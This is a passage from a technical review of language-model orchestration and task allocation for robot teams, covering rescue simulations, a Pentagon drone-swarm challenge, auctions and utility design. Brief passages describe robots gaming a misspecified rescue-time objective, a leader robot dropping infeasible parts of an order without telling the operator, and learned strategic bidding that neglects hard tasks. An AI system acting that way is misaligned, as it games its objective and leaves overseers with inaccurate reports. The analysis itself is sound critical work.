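With about 35 people in a run, the lead over SPINE-HT amounts to roughly three people, which is a small difference to judge from five runs. The version with the whole history in its prompt had the coverage routine and the extra calls, which SPINE-HT lacked, yet SPINE-HT rescued more people. Either a long history does a lot of harm or these figures are fairly noisy. The collapse of CoMuRoS is too large to be noise. But Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt the main mechanisms of both competitors in their own simulator instead of running the original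 programs, and they left out some of CoMuRoS's features, including its chat with the operator. The result counts against how CoMuRoS decides when to replan, in a mission it wasn't built for.

CoMuRoS looks faster than the full system in the time column, at 90 steps against 102, because the average covers only people whom the robots rescued. That average would be a misspecified objective, since an engineer who tuned an orchestrator to reduce it could end up with one that rescues the nearest few people quickly and leaves the rest.

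Calling the model on a fixed schedule instead of in response to events cut the cost to about a third and slightly lowered the rescue rate, but people waited 137 steps on average, almost an hour longer than with the full system. The main runs used Claude Sonnet 5.0. The design also worked with other language models, rescuing 96.9% of civilians with GPT-5.6 Terra and 91.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The experiments all ran in simulation, and the operator could not change the order once the mission had begun. Mendoza and colleagues leave such changes to future work. Every prompt includes the mission text unchanged, so the goal cannot drift because the order was lost in a long conversation. But if the hospital evacuates at noon, the one o'clock prompt will still include the order for a clear hospital road.

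### Forty robots in a chemical plant

In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the language model only to break tasks into subtasks. Experts first turn written emergency plans into temporal-logic formulas, and a planning program uses the formulas to work out which tasks must come before others. A search program finds the most similar case in a library of emergency plans and adds it to the language model's prompt. For a high-voltage fire, the library's plan is to inspect the site, cut the power or spray foam, and then watch until the fire is out. The model usually produces more than one candidate plan. An operator confirms or corrects the result, and an optimisation program assigns the subtasks.

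Having several candidate plans is useful when the preferred one can't be carried out. In one simulated gas fire, the preferred plan required a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding one, and the system switched to a plan that used water, which the drone found 35 seconds later.

In simulations with 40 robots of five kinds, this system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best of seven competing systems. End-to-end planners, in which a language model wrote every robot's actions directly with no other planner, all completed less than 26%. About 44% of their errors were in assigning subtasks to robots, 40% were in generating the subtasks, and the remaining 16% or so were in putting tasks in order.

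The assignment errors are easy to understand because there are $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion, ways to share 15 subtasks among five robots, even before ordering the work. An optimisation program can search these options systematically, while a language model generates one plausible answer. LiP-LLM, a competitor that also left scheduling to an optimisation program, made one assignment error, while other systems made between four and eight. This supports Mendoza and colleagues' design, in which the language model never assigns a ground robot.

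Errors in generating subtasks cannot be fixed this way. Chen and colleagues tested each part of their system by removing it. Without the operator's confirmation, plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. Removing the library of emergency plans lowered them slightly more, to 5.4 and 47.3. The quality score reflects how closely a plan matches one that experts wrote, so we should expect human correction to raise it. The drop in finished tasks is better evidence that the corrections mattered.

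The operators often corrected mistakes about what the robots had seen. In one case, the vision system labelled a bottle of disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, which would have made it impossible to treat a badly injured person. In another, the software classed a cloud of green smoke as a useful resource, and an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. A formula about the order of tasks cannot detect either mistake.

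These confirmations slow planning, which took 15.2 seconds with a person involved and 2.5 seconds without. In an 11-minute simulated mission with 41 tasks and 155 subtasks, one operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds. Chen and colleagues describe the human role as sparse, high-level guidance, but that rate does not seem sparse. The system also had a person's help in scoring 96%, as did only two of its seven competitors, so the operator may account for some of its lead.

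The system also ran on eight real robots in a model plant of 16 by 14 metres, where it completed every task. The flood order lacked a priority, but the formulas put rescuing people ahead of all other tasks. Seven minutes into the trial, a wheeled robot that was fighting a fire detected an injured person, but no robot in its group could carry out a rescue. The system passed the rescue to another group, which was also fighting a fire, and scheduled it to follow that fire. The rescue began 70 seconds later, when the fire was out.

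A rule about order decides only which task starts next, so it does not pull a robot away from a task it has already started. Under the same arrangement, a flood robot that heard someone shouting from a side street would probably finish moving its tree first, which might surprise an operator who had written "people come first".

### Robots that keep the original order

In both of these systems, a central program turns the order into subtasks, and each robot receives only its own part. In *D-VLC* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the robots do more of this work themselves. The simulated team has two drones and a wheeled robot with an arm, and each robot uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. One robot leads and proposes a list of subtasks. The others check the list against what they can see and what each machine can do, and should object if, for example, it requires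 picking something up and no robot has a gripper. Once the others approve, every robot stores the list together with the original order.

From then on, no central program directs the team. Each robot looks around, chooses where to go next, shares short updates and asks for help when it needs an ability it lacks. In one trial, the order was to find a clock and a garage in a house. A drone found the clock, and the team kept looking for the garage. A drone then came to a closed door and asked the robot with the arm to open it, and the team later found the garage.

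Because each robot stores the original order, it can still compare the operator's words with what it sees if the list of subtasks is too narrow. The robots also check completion against the order and everything the team has found, so a robot that finishes its own subtask should not end the mission for everyone. In Mendoza and colleagues' design, a ground robot that lost contact behind a tall building would have the instruction to inspect block 12 but not the reason for it. A robot that also stored the original order would have that reason and could look for other useful work.

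The review is weaker than it sounds, though, because the leader's instructions allow it to leave out any part of the order that the robots cannot do. If a parked car blocked the hospital road and no flood robot could move it, the leader could leave the car off the list, and the reviewers could approve because the list covers everything the team can do. Nothing in this exchange requires anyone to tell the operator that the road will stay blocked. The robots might notice the omission when they check their results against the original order, but an ambulance may have tried the road by then.

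The reviewers must also approve a list if someone has already raised their only objection, even if the leader has not fixed the problem. Zhou and colleagues introduced this rule so that repeated objections would not delay the mission. As a result, reviewers can approve a list that they still object to. To find out whether they agreed with it, an operator would have to read the exchange, where each objection is limited to 25 words.

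The robot team succeeded in 76.7% to 90% of trials across three kinds of search, depending on the language model. A simpler version, which chose its next destination from the geometry of the map alone, succeeded in 66.7%. Because both versions used the same perception, communication and ability checks, the comparison shows that a language model helps robots choose where to look, but not whether reviewing the leader's proposal helps. The failures included objects that the model missed and missions that it wrongly judged complete.

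Researchers disagree about which arrangement will scale better, and a simulation with three robots is too small to settle the question. Zhou and colleagues regard central planning as a bottleneck that causes delays. Mendoza and colleagues read the literature as favouring central planners in complex environments, but think large areas and short-range radios may require a mixture.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

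The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a prize competition, also seeks to turn plain-language orders into instructions for many machines, and its possible uses include weapons. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched it on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Commanders would give orders by voice, text or touch. The group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted them to use plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

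Companies had until 25 January to apply. The work then proceeded in stages called sprints, each harder than the last, and a company that failed one was eliminated. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, companies had to be ready to start testing within 10 days of selection, and the later sprints were to follow over six months.

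The guidance for companies included sample orders. One was to place craft 1 to 5 "in echelon left", a standard diagonal formation. Another was to hold position, save battery and wait for further orders unless a threat crossed a named line. The first order leaves a translator very little to decide, but the second requires somebody to decide what counts as a threat, including whether a fishing boat that drifts over the line is one.

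This matters for judging how far a limit to "translation" restricts a language model. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI worked with two defence companies the Pentagon had selected. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands and give it no role in the drones' behaviour.

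That boundary is clear if the model closely restates the order in machine-readable form. It is much less clear if the model works like the one in Mendoza and colleagues' orchestrator, which also turns words into instructions but, in doing so, decides which subtasks exist, what they wait for and, in effect, when the search is over. The two unnamed people's account does not make clear which kind of translation OpenAI's model performs.

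A Pentagon video from the same month shows how easily it can become unclear who made a decision. In what appeared to be a related experiment, one drone led three others in a strike on three simulated tanks. The narrator said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both accounts could be true if "identify" meant finding the tanks the operator had already chosen, but a viewer could not tell that from the video.

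The guidance also required an orchestrator to work when contact came and went, and said it might eventually have to run without any link to the cloud. It also had to show operators accurately which machines they could reach, to prevent "false assumptions of control". The first requirement conflicts with the use of large online models, which Mendoza and colleagues point out may be unavailable when a disaster has damaged the network. Smaller models can run locally, but when Chen and colleagues compared models, a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters succeeded at generating subtasks 85% of the time, and one with 1.7 billion never did.

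On 19 November the department announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America reported that the evaluation looked for software that works with any maker's vehicles, handles large numbers of them and lets operators assign tasks and understand what the machines are doing. The announcement included no success rates, and the department will publish the results when the challenge ends. The most useful figure would be how often the machines' instructions matched what the commander meant. Shattuck's field experiment measured this for human subordinates, and the same procedure would work for an orchestrator.

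## Assigning subtasks to robots

An operator with the right list of subtasks may still not get what the order meant, because someone or something has to decide which robot does each one. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) set out what became the standard classification of this problem. It defines a task as a subgoal that the overall goal requires and that robots can achieve independently of the other subgoals. Gerkey and Matarić call independence a strong assumption, and it fails early in the flood order because no robot can escort the people in block 9 to the school until the branch is off the hospital road.

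### Easy and hard allocation problems

The classification depends on whether a robot can do several subtasks at once, whether a subtask can need several robots, and whether the program assigns work only for the present moment or plans ahead. The flood team could meet any of these cases:

| Flood example | Class | Finding the best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Three robots each take one of three blocks | Single-task robots, single-robot tasks, instantaneous | Fast and exact |
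| Four robots share 40 blocks, each with an ordered list | Single-task robots, single-robot tasks, time-extended | NP-hard |
| Some fallen trees take two robots to move | Single-task robots, multi-robot tasks, instantaneous | NP-hard |
| Drones look for people and film the road at once, and some places need two cameras | Multi-task robots, multi-robot tasks, instantaneous | NP-hard |

"NP-hard" means that no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case, so engineers usually settle for a good one.

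*A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends the classification to subtasks that affect one another. Sims (2022) lists the four resulting classes, which run from no dependency to complex dependency. With an in-schedule dependency, how efficiently a robot can search block 12 depends on where it was before. With a cross-schedule dependency, it depends on what another robot is doing. In the complex class, the best way to split the work depends on which robots are free to do it. For example, two robots could push a tree off the hospital road, or one robot could clear a side street. A planner cannot choose between these options without considering the allocation.

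### The assignment formula

In the easiest case, let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of giving subtask $j$ to robot $i$, such as the minutes the robot would need. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if robot $i$ gets subtask $j$, and 0 otherwise. The program then solves

$$\min_x \sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}\,x_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j x_{ij}\le 1,\qquad \sum_i x_{ij}=1,\qquad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

The first condition is that each robot gets at most one subtask, and the second is that each subtask goes to exactly one robot. Gerkey and Matarić solved cases with 300 robots and 300 subtasks in under a second on a 700 MHz processor.

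Suppose robot A is one minute from the fallen branch and two minutes from block 12, while robot B is two minutes from the branch and ten from block 12. Assigning the shortest trip first sends A to the branch and B to block 12, for a total of 11 minutes. The formula compares whole allocations, so it sends A to block 12 and B to the branch, for a total of four. Many robot teams nevertheless use the first method, called greedy allocation. If the program maximises the robots' usefulness, greedy allocation always achieves at least half the best total, but if it minimises travel time, there is no such limit on how many minutes greedy allocation can waste. Language models also do badly at allocation, which accounted for the largest share of errors by the end-to-end planners that Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested.

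The second condition is easy to forget. The formula Mendoza and colleagues printed for their disaster orchestrator allows at most one robot per subtask but doesn't require any, so the best solution under the formula would be to leave every robot parked. Their robots did rescue people, so the program must contain a requirement that the printed formula lacks.

Apart from such conditions, the operator's objective enters the formula only through the costs. Gerkey and Matarić note that optimising the team's overall performance directly would be ideal, but a program usually can't measure that performance during a mission or predict how each allocation would change it. Instead, each robot estimates the quality $Q$ of the work it would do and the cost $C$ of doing it. Its utility for the subtask is $Q-C$, or zero if it cannot do the subtask or if $C$ is at least as high as $Q$.

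In Gerkey and Matarić's example, a robot that does a job with quality 20 at cost 10 ties with one that does it with quality 15 at cost 5. Whether the two are equally suitable depends on the job. A drone's quick look at a roof might reasonably replace a slow inspection when the aim is to map the damage, but less so when somebody might be under the roof. Whoever sets the scale for quality and cost makes that judgement for every later mission. Gerkey and Matarić warn that leaving a relevant factor out of the calculation can have "detrimental, if not catastrophic" effects.

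### Announcement, bid and award

A central program needs every robot's costs before it can solve the formula. In an auction, the robots calculate their own costs and send bids. Research on such auctions grew from a procedure that Smith (1980) described in *The Contract Net Protocol*. He designed it for networks of computers, but it applies easily to the flood. A drone that sees somebody in block 9 becomes the manager of a new subtask, which is to confirm the sighting.

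1. The drone announces the subtask with a short description, the equipment a bidder must have, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. Each ground robot checks whether it qualifies and ranks the subtask against others on offer. When it is free, it bids on the one it ranks highest.
3. The drone ranks the bids, awards the subtask and sends the winner the details it needs to begin.
4. The winner does the work and reports back. The drone can cancel the subtask, or announce it again if the winner breaks down.

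Managers and the sensors they assign subtasks to can rank each other by different criteria. In Smith's simulation of a sensor network that mapped road traffic, sensors preferred the nearest manager because nearby links are more reliable. Managers preferred sensors of several types spread across their area. Neither criterion measures the quality of the map, so the result depended on how well Smith had judged the combined effect of the two.

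### Two robots and five people

Suppose two ground robots stand at markers 0 and 13 on a flooded street, and people are waiting at markers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Driving from one marker to the next takes a minute. In the plan with the least total travel, the robot at marker 0 drives to all five people and the other stays parked. The team drives for 10 minutes in total, and the last person waits 10 minutes.

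If the aim is to reach the last person as soon as possible, the best plan splits the work. The first robot goes to markers 2, 4 and 6, and the second goes to 10 and 8. The team now drives for 11 minutes in total, one more than before, but nobody waits more than six minutes. The person at marker 10 gets help after three minutes instead of ten.

Both plans are optimal and reach everyone. An operator who said "find everyone" would almost certainly want the second, unless the batteries were nearly flat. But the order doesn't specify what to minimize, so whoever programmed the allocation makes that choice, perhaps months before the flood.

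The same choice can hide inside an auction. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, analysed auctions in which the robots bid in rounds and the lowest bid in each round wins one target. Let $L(T)$ be the length of a robot's shortest route through the set of targets $T$ it has already won. For a new target $t$, it bids the distance that $t$ would add:

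$$\text{bid} = L(T\cup\{t\}) - L(T).$$

On the flooded street, the first robot wins marker 2 with a bid of 2. Marker 4 would then add two minutes to its route, while the second robot's lowest bid is 3, for marker 10. The first robot therefore wins marker 4 too, and keeps winning with bids of 2 until it has been assigned all five people.

If each robot instead bids the full length of its new route, $L(T\cup\{t\})$, the first robot wins marker 2 with a bid of 2 and the second wins marker 10 with a bid of 3. The remaining winning bids are 4, 5 and 6, and with the resulting split the robots reach the last person as soon as possible. Robots exchange the same kinds of message in both auctions, and the code differs by one subtraction.

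*Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) analysed bidding rules for a variety of team objectives and gave the first theoretical guarantees for them. *The Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination* (Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues, 2005) proposed a systematic way to derive the bidding rule from the team objective, and tried it on three objectives. Starting from the objective is safer, because an engineer who starts with a convenient bid, such as added distance, also chooses a team objective, possibly without noticing.

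With added-distance bids, total travel is at most twice the minimum. The time until the last arrival is at most twice the number of robots times the minimum, or 12 times the minimum for six robots. These are worst cases, and Koenig and colleagues report that total travel in experiments was close to the minimum. Their proof also assumes that a trip takes the same effort for every robot and in both directions. A team of drones and ground robots doesn't meet the first assumption, and a strong current could violate the second.

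### Bidding for a bundle

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which lets each robot bid on a series of subtasks before it hears back from the others. Each robot keeps a list of the subtasks it is bidding on, called its bundle, and a record of the highest bid it knows of for every subtask. In the bidding phase, it works out how much each remaining subtask would add to its total score if done at the best point on its route. It skips any subtask for which it already knows of a higher bid, adds the most valuable of the rest to its bundle and bids the added score. It repeats this until the bundle is full or no subtask is left that it could win.

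Suppose reaching a person immediately is worth 100 points, and the value falls by a tenth with every minute of waiting. If neither robot has heard from the other yet, both bid for everyone:

| Person at marker | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot from 0 | 81 | 66 | 53 | 43 | 35 |
| Robot from 13 | 31 | 39 | 48 | 59 | 73 |

When the robots exchange bids, the first robot finds that it has lost marker 8. It also releases marker 10, which it added later, because it calculated that bid assuming it would go to marker 8 first. The second robot likewise gives up markers 6, 4 and 2. As long as the messages arrive, the team ends with the same three-and-two split as before.

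Choi and colleagues proved that the final allocation earns at least 50% of the best possible score if the robots have accurate information and the scores show diminishing returns:

$$c_{ij}[b]\;\ge\;c_{ij}[b\oplus b'].$$

Here $c_{ij}[b]$ is what subtask $j$ would add to robot $i$'s score when its bundle is $b$, and $b\oplus b'$ is $b$ with the subtasks in $b'$ added at the end. The condition means that taking on other subtasks never makes a subtask more valuable to the robot.

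A natural way to score "help people without wasting the battery" can break this condition. Suppose the score adds 20 points for each person helped and subtracts one point for each minute of driving, and two people are 15 and 16 minutes away in the same direction. The farther person adds only 4 points if the robot makes the trip only for them, but 19 if it is already driving to the nearer one. The 50% guarantee therefore doesn't cover this score.

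The guarantee also applies to total points rather than the number of people helped. On the flooded street, the best total is about 332 points. A plan that reached only the people at markers 2, 4 and 10 would earn 220, well above half. The algorithm would do better here because both robots have room in their bundles, but an operator who heard "at least 50% of optimal" might not realise that a plan could meet that guarantee and still leave two people without help.

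### Wrong lists of abilities

All of these methods rely on a list of what each robot can do. In Mendoza and colleagues' system, a subtask has infinite cost for a robot that cannot perform it, so the robot never gets that subtask. In the contract net, a robot compares its equipment with the requirements in the announcement. Neither method tests the robot's ability before assigning the subtask.

In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' model chemical plant, correct lists of the robots' abilities let the system pass a rescue to a group that could carry it out. If the robot that found the injured person had been wrongly listed as able to do the rescue, it would probably have won the task because it was already there.

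Reporting the failure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a ground robot's pushing arm has jammed but the list still includes it. The robot drives to the branch, fails and reports this. If the program then runs the assignment again with the same list, it will choose the same robot, because that robot is already next to the branch. In Mendoza and colleagues' design, the language model receives the report and could cancel or change the subtask, but the cost formula has no term for earlier failures.

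The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a robot that could do the work never bids. If every robot replies that it is ineligible, Smith suggests that the manager may loosen the requirements. This is reasonable if they were too strict. But if a night search required a heat camera and the manager drops that requirement to get a bid, a robot with an ordinary camera can be assigned the block, drive through it in the dark and report it as searched.

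### Bids that ignore other subtasks

Koenig and colleagues show how much travel time a team can waste when each robot bids on every target separately, ignoring any others it might visit. Suppose five robots are each 100 minutes from a different person, and the five people are a minute apart in a row. Each robot makes the lowest bid for its own person, so all five set out and drive 500 minutes in total. One robot could have visited everyone in 104. The ratio between these two totals has no upper limit as robots are added and distances grow, and they conclude that separate bidding can be arbitrarily bad.

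Separate bidding can be arbitrarily bad for total travel. But sending all five robots makes the last arrival slightly earlier, at 100 minutes instead of 104, and separate bidding also happens to produce the faster split on the flooded street. Ignoring the links between subtasks is still a mistake, but how much harm it does depends on the objective, and the usual proof assumes an objective that a rescue team may not have.

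Dependencies in time are harder to put into a bid. Mendoza and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the assignment program only subtasks whose predecessors are complete. This keeps a robot from starting the escort too early, but it also means that no robot is assigned the escort in advance, so the nearest one may have driven off by the time the branch is gone. Whitten, Choi and colleagues extend the bundle algorithm in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* to subtasks whose value depends on whether, or when, another robot does a different one. A pessimistic robot bids on such a subtask only after another robot has taken the one it depends on, while an optimistic robot bids first and gives the subtask up later if no partner appears. If a tree takes two robots to move, two pessimistic robots would each wait for the other and neither would bid, while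 optimistic ones might wait beside the tree for a while without being able to move it.

An engineer could also combine linked subtasks into one large job for a group of robots. Gerkey and Matarić point out that this only moves the difficulty, because somebody then has to estimate how well each possible group would do the whole job.

### Subtasks that no robot takes

If there are more subtasks than robots, the assignment formula cannot give every subtask a robot. A program might instead require every robot to have a subtask, and the solution that uses the fewest resources then tends to leave out the subtasks that need the most. In a flood, these are often the blocks that are hardest to reach, where people may be in the most trouble. Gerkey and Matarić's utility has a similar effect. It gives a zero both to a block the robot cannot search and to one that would take more resources to search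 than the search is worth, so an operator who sees the zero can't tell which it is.

In Smith's protocol, when no robot bids on a subtask, the manager can ask for an immediate reply, and each robot answers that it is busy, is ineligible or ranked the subtask low. If they all ranked it low, the manager can wait and announce the subtask again, or do the subtask itself. Smith also doubted that a single priority number could settle the ranking, since that would work only if everyone agreed on what is important and importance had only one dimension.

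Assigning a robot to one subtask without considering what else it could do can ruin a mission. This happened in Mendoza and colleagues' 2026 simulation, when the language model in the orchestrator CoMuRoS kept assigning drones to escort people. The drones surveyed at 4.2 metres per second but escorted at 1.4, a walking pace. Each escort got one group to safety sooner but slowed one of the team's best searchers to a third of its survey speed. The model didn't account for the people the drone would otherwise have found.

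Mendoza and colleagues' own system carries unassigned subtasks over to the next round, but a demanding subtask can go unassigned in every round. In 2025, Guillet, Grand and colleagues developed a way for a person to step in. They changed the bundle algorithm so that one participant can bid on behalf of another, which allows anything from a fully decentralised team to one whose allocation a human controls completely. In simulation, the new version kept the original's solution quality and ability to reach agreement. If somebody noticed that a block was being neglected, the flood operator could place a high bid on it on behalf of a ground robot.

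### Robots that keep turning back

Robots can also leave a subtask unfinished after starting it. Suppose block 12 is ten minutes' drive from the depot, and a quick job comes up at the depot every four minutes. A ground robot sets out for block 12. Four minutes later, the new job is four minutes behind it and block 12 is still six minutes ahead, so the robot turns back to the closer job. It does the work waiting at the depot, sets out again and turns back after another four minutes. It never reaches block 12, although every decision minimised the travel time to its next job.

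Robot football teams met a related problem early. Their programs typically reconsider the players' roles about ten times a second, which can make robots swap roles too often. One team in Gerkey and Matarić's survey reduced the swapping by letting two robots exchange roles only if both would gain. Mendoza and colleagues add a small penalty for switching. In the depot example, the penalty would have to exceed the two-minute difference between the two drives to prevent a switch.

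Another remedy is to give a subtask higher priority the longer it waits. If the program subtracts one minute from a subtask's time for every minute of waiting, block 12 counts as two minutes when the new job appears and the new job counts as four, so the robot keeps driving toward block 12. ALLIANCE, a robot architecture from the 1990s, does something similar with a number called impatience, which rises while a subtask remains undone.

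Too much commitment is also harmful. Smith noticed that urgent tasks in his system could wait behind less important ones, because a computer finished its current work before starting anything else. If tasks arrive one at a time without warning and robots can never change assignments, giving each task to the best free robot guarantees only a third of the best possible utility, and no other method can guarantee more. An engineer who chooses a switching penalty therefore decides how long a newly found person may have to wait for a robot to finish clearing a tree.

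### What the winner has been told

A robot can win a subtask without any information about the objective behind it. Smith kept the task description in an announcement brief to keep messages short, and the award adds only what the winner needs to begin, so the manager does not pass on the reason for the subtask. If the winner splits its subtask and auctions the parts, it becomes the manager of those parts, and the robots that win them are one step further from the operator's order.

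Suppose a ground robot wins the subtask "confirm the sighting at marker 6" and finds nobody there. If it has only the subtask, it correctly reports that the place is empty and becomes free for other work. If it also had the order to find everyone still in the district, it could check the nearby doorways first. A manager can order that search instead, but only while the radio works. Cancelling a task also depends on the radio. In Smith's protocol, ending a contract ends all its subcontracts, but a robot out of range will not receive the message.

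Giving each robot only its subtask keeps messages short, lets an engineer check the robot's behaviour against a narrow instruction, and prevents the robot from misreading the wider order. The robots in *D-VLC*, which store the whole order, sometimes wrongly judged the mission complete.

An auction also works with robots that have no information about the flood, as long as they bid their true costs. Koenig and colleagues say that strategic bidding doesn't arise in their setting because the same people control both the auction and the robots' preferences. But that control may not prevent strategic bidding if a designer rewards each robot for the number of subtasks it completes. A learning program could then raise a robot's score by bidding too low on quick jobs near the depot and never bidding on block 12.

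## Choosing what each robot should maximise

A robot programmed to maximise a numerical score, with points for every subtask it completes, may never go to block 12, even if the team needs it there. The designer has to find a scoring rule under which the team does well when each robot tries only to raise its own score.

Let $W(a)$ be the value of the team objective, such as the number of people found, when the robots make the choices $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The designer gives each robot $i$ a local objective $U_i(a)$, and the robot picks the option that maximises it given the other robots' choices.

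*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) showed that local objectives that differ from $W$ can guarantee a better result, as measured by $W$, than the obvious choice of giving every robot $W$ itself.

### Where the robots stop

Suppose the robots take turns to change their choices and stop when no robot can gain by changing alone. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices $a^*$ with

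$$U_i(a^*_i, a^*_{-i}) \ge U_i(a_i, a^*_{-i})$$

for every robot $i$ and every option $a_i$ open to it, where $a_{-i}$ means the choices of all the other robots. One problem can have several equilibria, some much worse for the team than others. The price of anarchy compares the worst of them with the best that the team could do:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\min_{a^*} W(a^*)}{\max_{a} W(a)}.$$

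A scoring rule's price of anarchy is the lowest price of anarchy it gives on any problem the team might face. Despite the name, a higher value is better, and 1 is perfect. This worst-case measure suits a designer who has to write the rule before the flood, without knowing how many robots will be working or which blocks each can reach.

### Two drones and three blocks

Suppose blocks a and b each hold one person and block c is empty. Drone 1 can search a or b, and drone 2 can search a or c. The best plan is for drone 1 to search b and drone 2 to search a, which finds both people.

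The first rule in the table scores a drone only on what it adds, so it gets one point for finding a person no other drone is finding and nothing for a duplicate search. The second rule gives each drone 0.4 points when both search the same occupied block.

| Drone 1 | Drone 2 | People found | Points only for what a drone adds | 0.4 points for a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | 1 | Stable | Drone 2 moves to a |
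| a | a | 1 | Drone 1 moves to b | Drone 1 moves to b |
| b | c | 1 | Drone 2 moves to a | Drone 2 moves to a |
| b | a | 2 | Stable | Stable |

The first rule can leave the team stuck in the top row. Drone 1 would get one point at either of its blocks and drone 2 would get nothing at either of its own, so neither has a reason to move. Giving both drones $W$ to maximise doesn't help, because the number of people found doesn't rise if only one drone moves.

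Under the second rule, drone 2 moves from the empty block to a. Its search there finds nobody new, but it cuts drone 1's score from 1 to 0.4, and drone 1 then scores higher at b. In the only stable outcome, the drones find both people. An engineer who inspected the drones' programs might well think the 0.4 was a bug, since it rewards a search that adds nothing.

### How many points a duplicate should earn

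The first rule in the table is called marginal contribution:

$$U_i(a) = W(a) - W(a \text{ without robot } i).$$

This rule guarantees at least half of the best possible value when the team's aim is to cover as much value as possible and each block counts once. If the robots at an equilibrium have missed a block that the best plan searches, the robot that the plan sends there could move and collect the block's full value, so its present score must be at least that high. These robots' scores therefore total at least $W(\text{best}) - W(\text{equilibrium})$. But the scores can't total more than $W(\text{equilibrium})$, because only a robot searching a block alone gets points for it. So $W(\text{equilibrium})$ is at least half of $W(\text{best})$. The two drones in the top row reach exactly half, so no better guarantee is possible for this rule.

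*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) notes that giving every robot $W$ to maximise also guarantees exactly half. The auction-based bundle algorithm guarantees half too, under its own conditions.

Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, shows how to do better. Let $f(j)$ be the fraction of a block's value that each robot gets when $j$ robots search it, with $f(1) = 1$ and $f$ never rising as more robots arrive. For teams of any size, the price of anarchy is $1/(1+\chi)$, where $\chi$ is the smallest number that satisfies

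$$j f(j) - f(j+1) \le \chi \quad \text{for every } j.$$

For marginal contribution, $f(2) = 0$, so $\chi = 1$ and the guarantee is 1/2. Splitting the value equally, which sounds fairer, means $f(j) = 1/j$, so the left-hand side is $1 - 1/(j+1)$. This approaches 1 as teams grow, so the guarantee also falls towards 1/2.

Gairing chose the fractions so that the left-hand side is the same for every $j$. A lone robot gets the full value, two get 0.418 of it each, three get 0.254 each and four get 0.180 each. The first two values of the left-hand side are $1 - 0.418 = 0.582$ and $2 \times 0.418 - 0.254 = 0.582$. The guarantee is therefore $1/1.582$, or about 63%. Its exact value is $1 - 1/e$.

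Gairing also proved that no rule of this kind can guarantee more for teams of unlimited size. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, a central planner that could see every block could not guarantee more in reasonable computing time either, so having no planner does not lower the guarantee the team can achieve in that time.

Robots' shares of a value don't have to add up to the whole, as people's shares of real money often do. Two firms that split the income from a job, for example, have to divide all of it. If two drones each get 0.418 of a block's value, their shares add up to only 0.836, and the rest doesn't have to go to anyone.

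### A better worst case and a worse best case

Giving points for duplicates can also leave a block unsearched. Suppose drone 1 can search only block a, which holds one person, and drone 2 can search either a or block d, where the map's estimate is 0.3 people. If a duplicate earns 0.4 points, drone 2 goes to a because 0.4 is more than 0.3, and nobody searches d. Under marginal contribution, drone 2 would have gone to d.

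Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that a trade-off between the best and worst equilibria is unavoidable when each robot sees only its own options and how many robots have chosen them. Under marginal contribution, the best plan is always an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium may achieve only half as much as that plan. Under Gairing's rule, the worst equilibrium achieves at least 63% as much as the best plan, but in some problems even the best equilibrium achieves only 63%.

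The trade-off disappears if each robot also knows roughly how much the best unsearched block is worth within reach of the robots whose choices could affect its own. The robot uses marginal contribution if its own best unsearched block is worth at least as much, and Gairing's rule otherwise. The best plan is then always an equilibrium and the 63% guarantee still holds, but the robots need more radio traffic to get the extra information.

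All of this assumes that a search never misses anyone. If a drone spots each person with probability $p$, a second search has real value. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, studied a version of this problem in which $n_r$ vehicles try to acquire a target of value $v_r$:

$$W = \sum_r v_r\left(1-(1-p)^{n_r}\right).$$

With $p = 0.8$, the first drone at a block with one person adds 0.8 to the expected number found, and the second adds 0.16. For teams of up to ten, marginal contribution guarantees 55.6% of the best value, and the best rule that Paccagnan and Marden computed guarantees 68.8%. They also generated 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles and found the worst equilibrium of each. The lowest results were 71.5% for marginal contribution and 80.2% for the computed rule, so both rules did better on typical problems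 than their guarantees suggest.

Teams are harder to design for when their robots are worth more together than separately. If the value at a site grows with the square of the number of robots there, the best guarantee for six robots is $6/36$, or one sixth. That is a weak guarantee for a flood team with a lot of heavy lifting to do.

### A drone that cannot see the others

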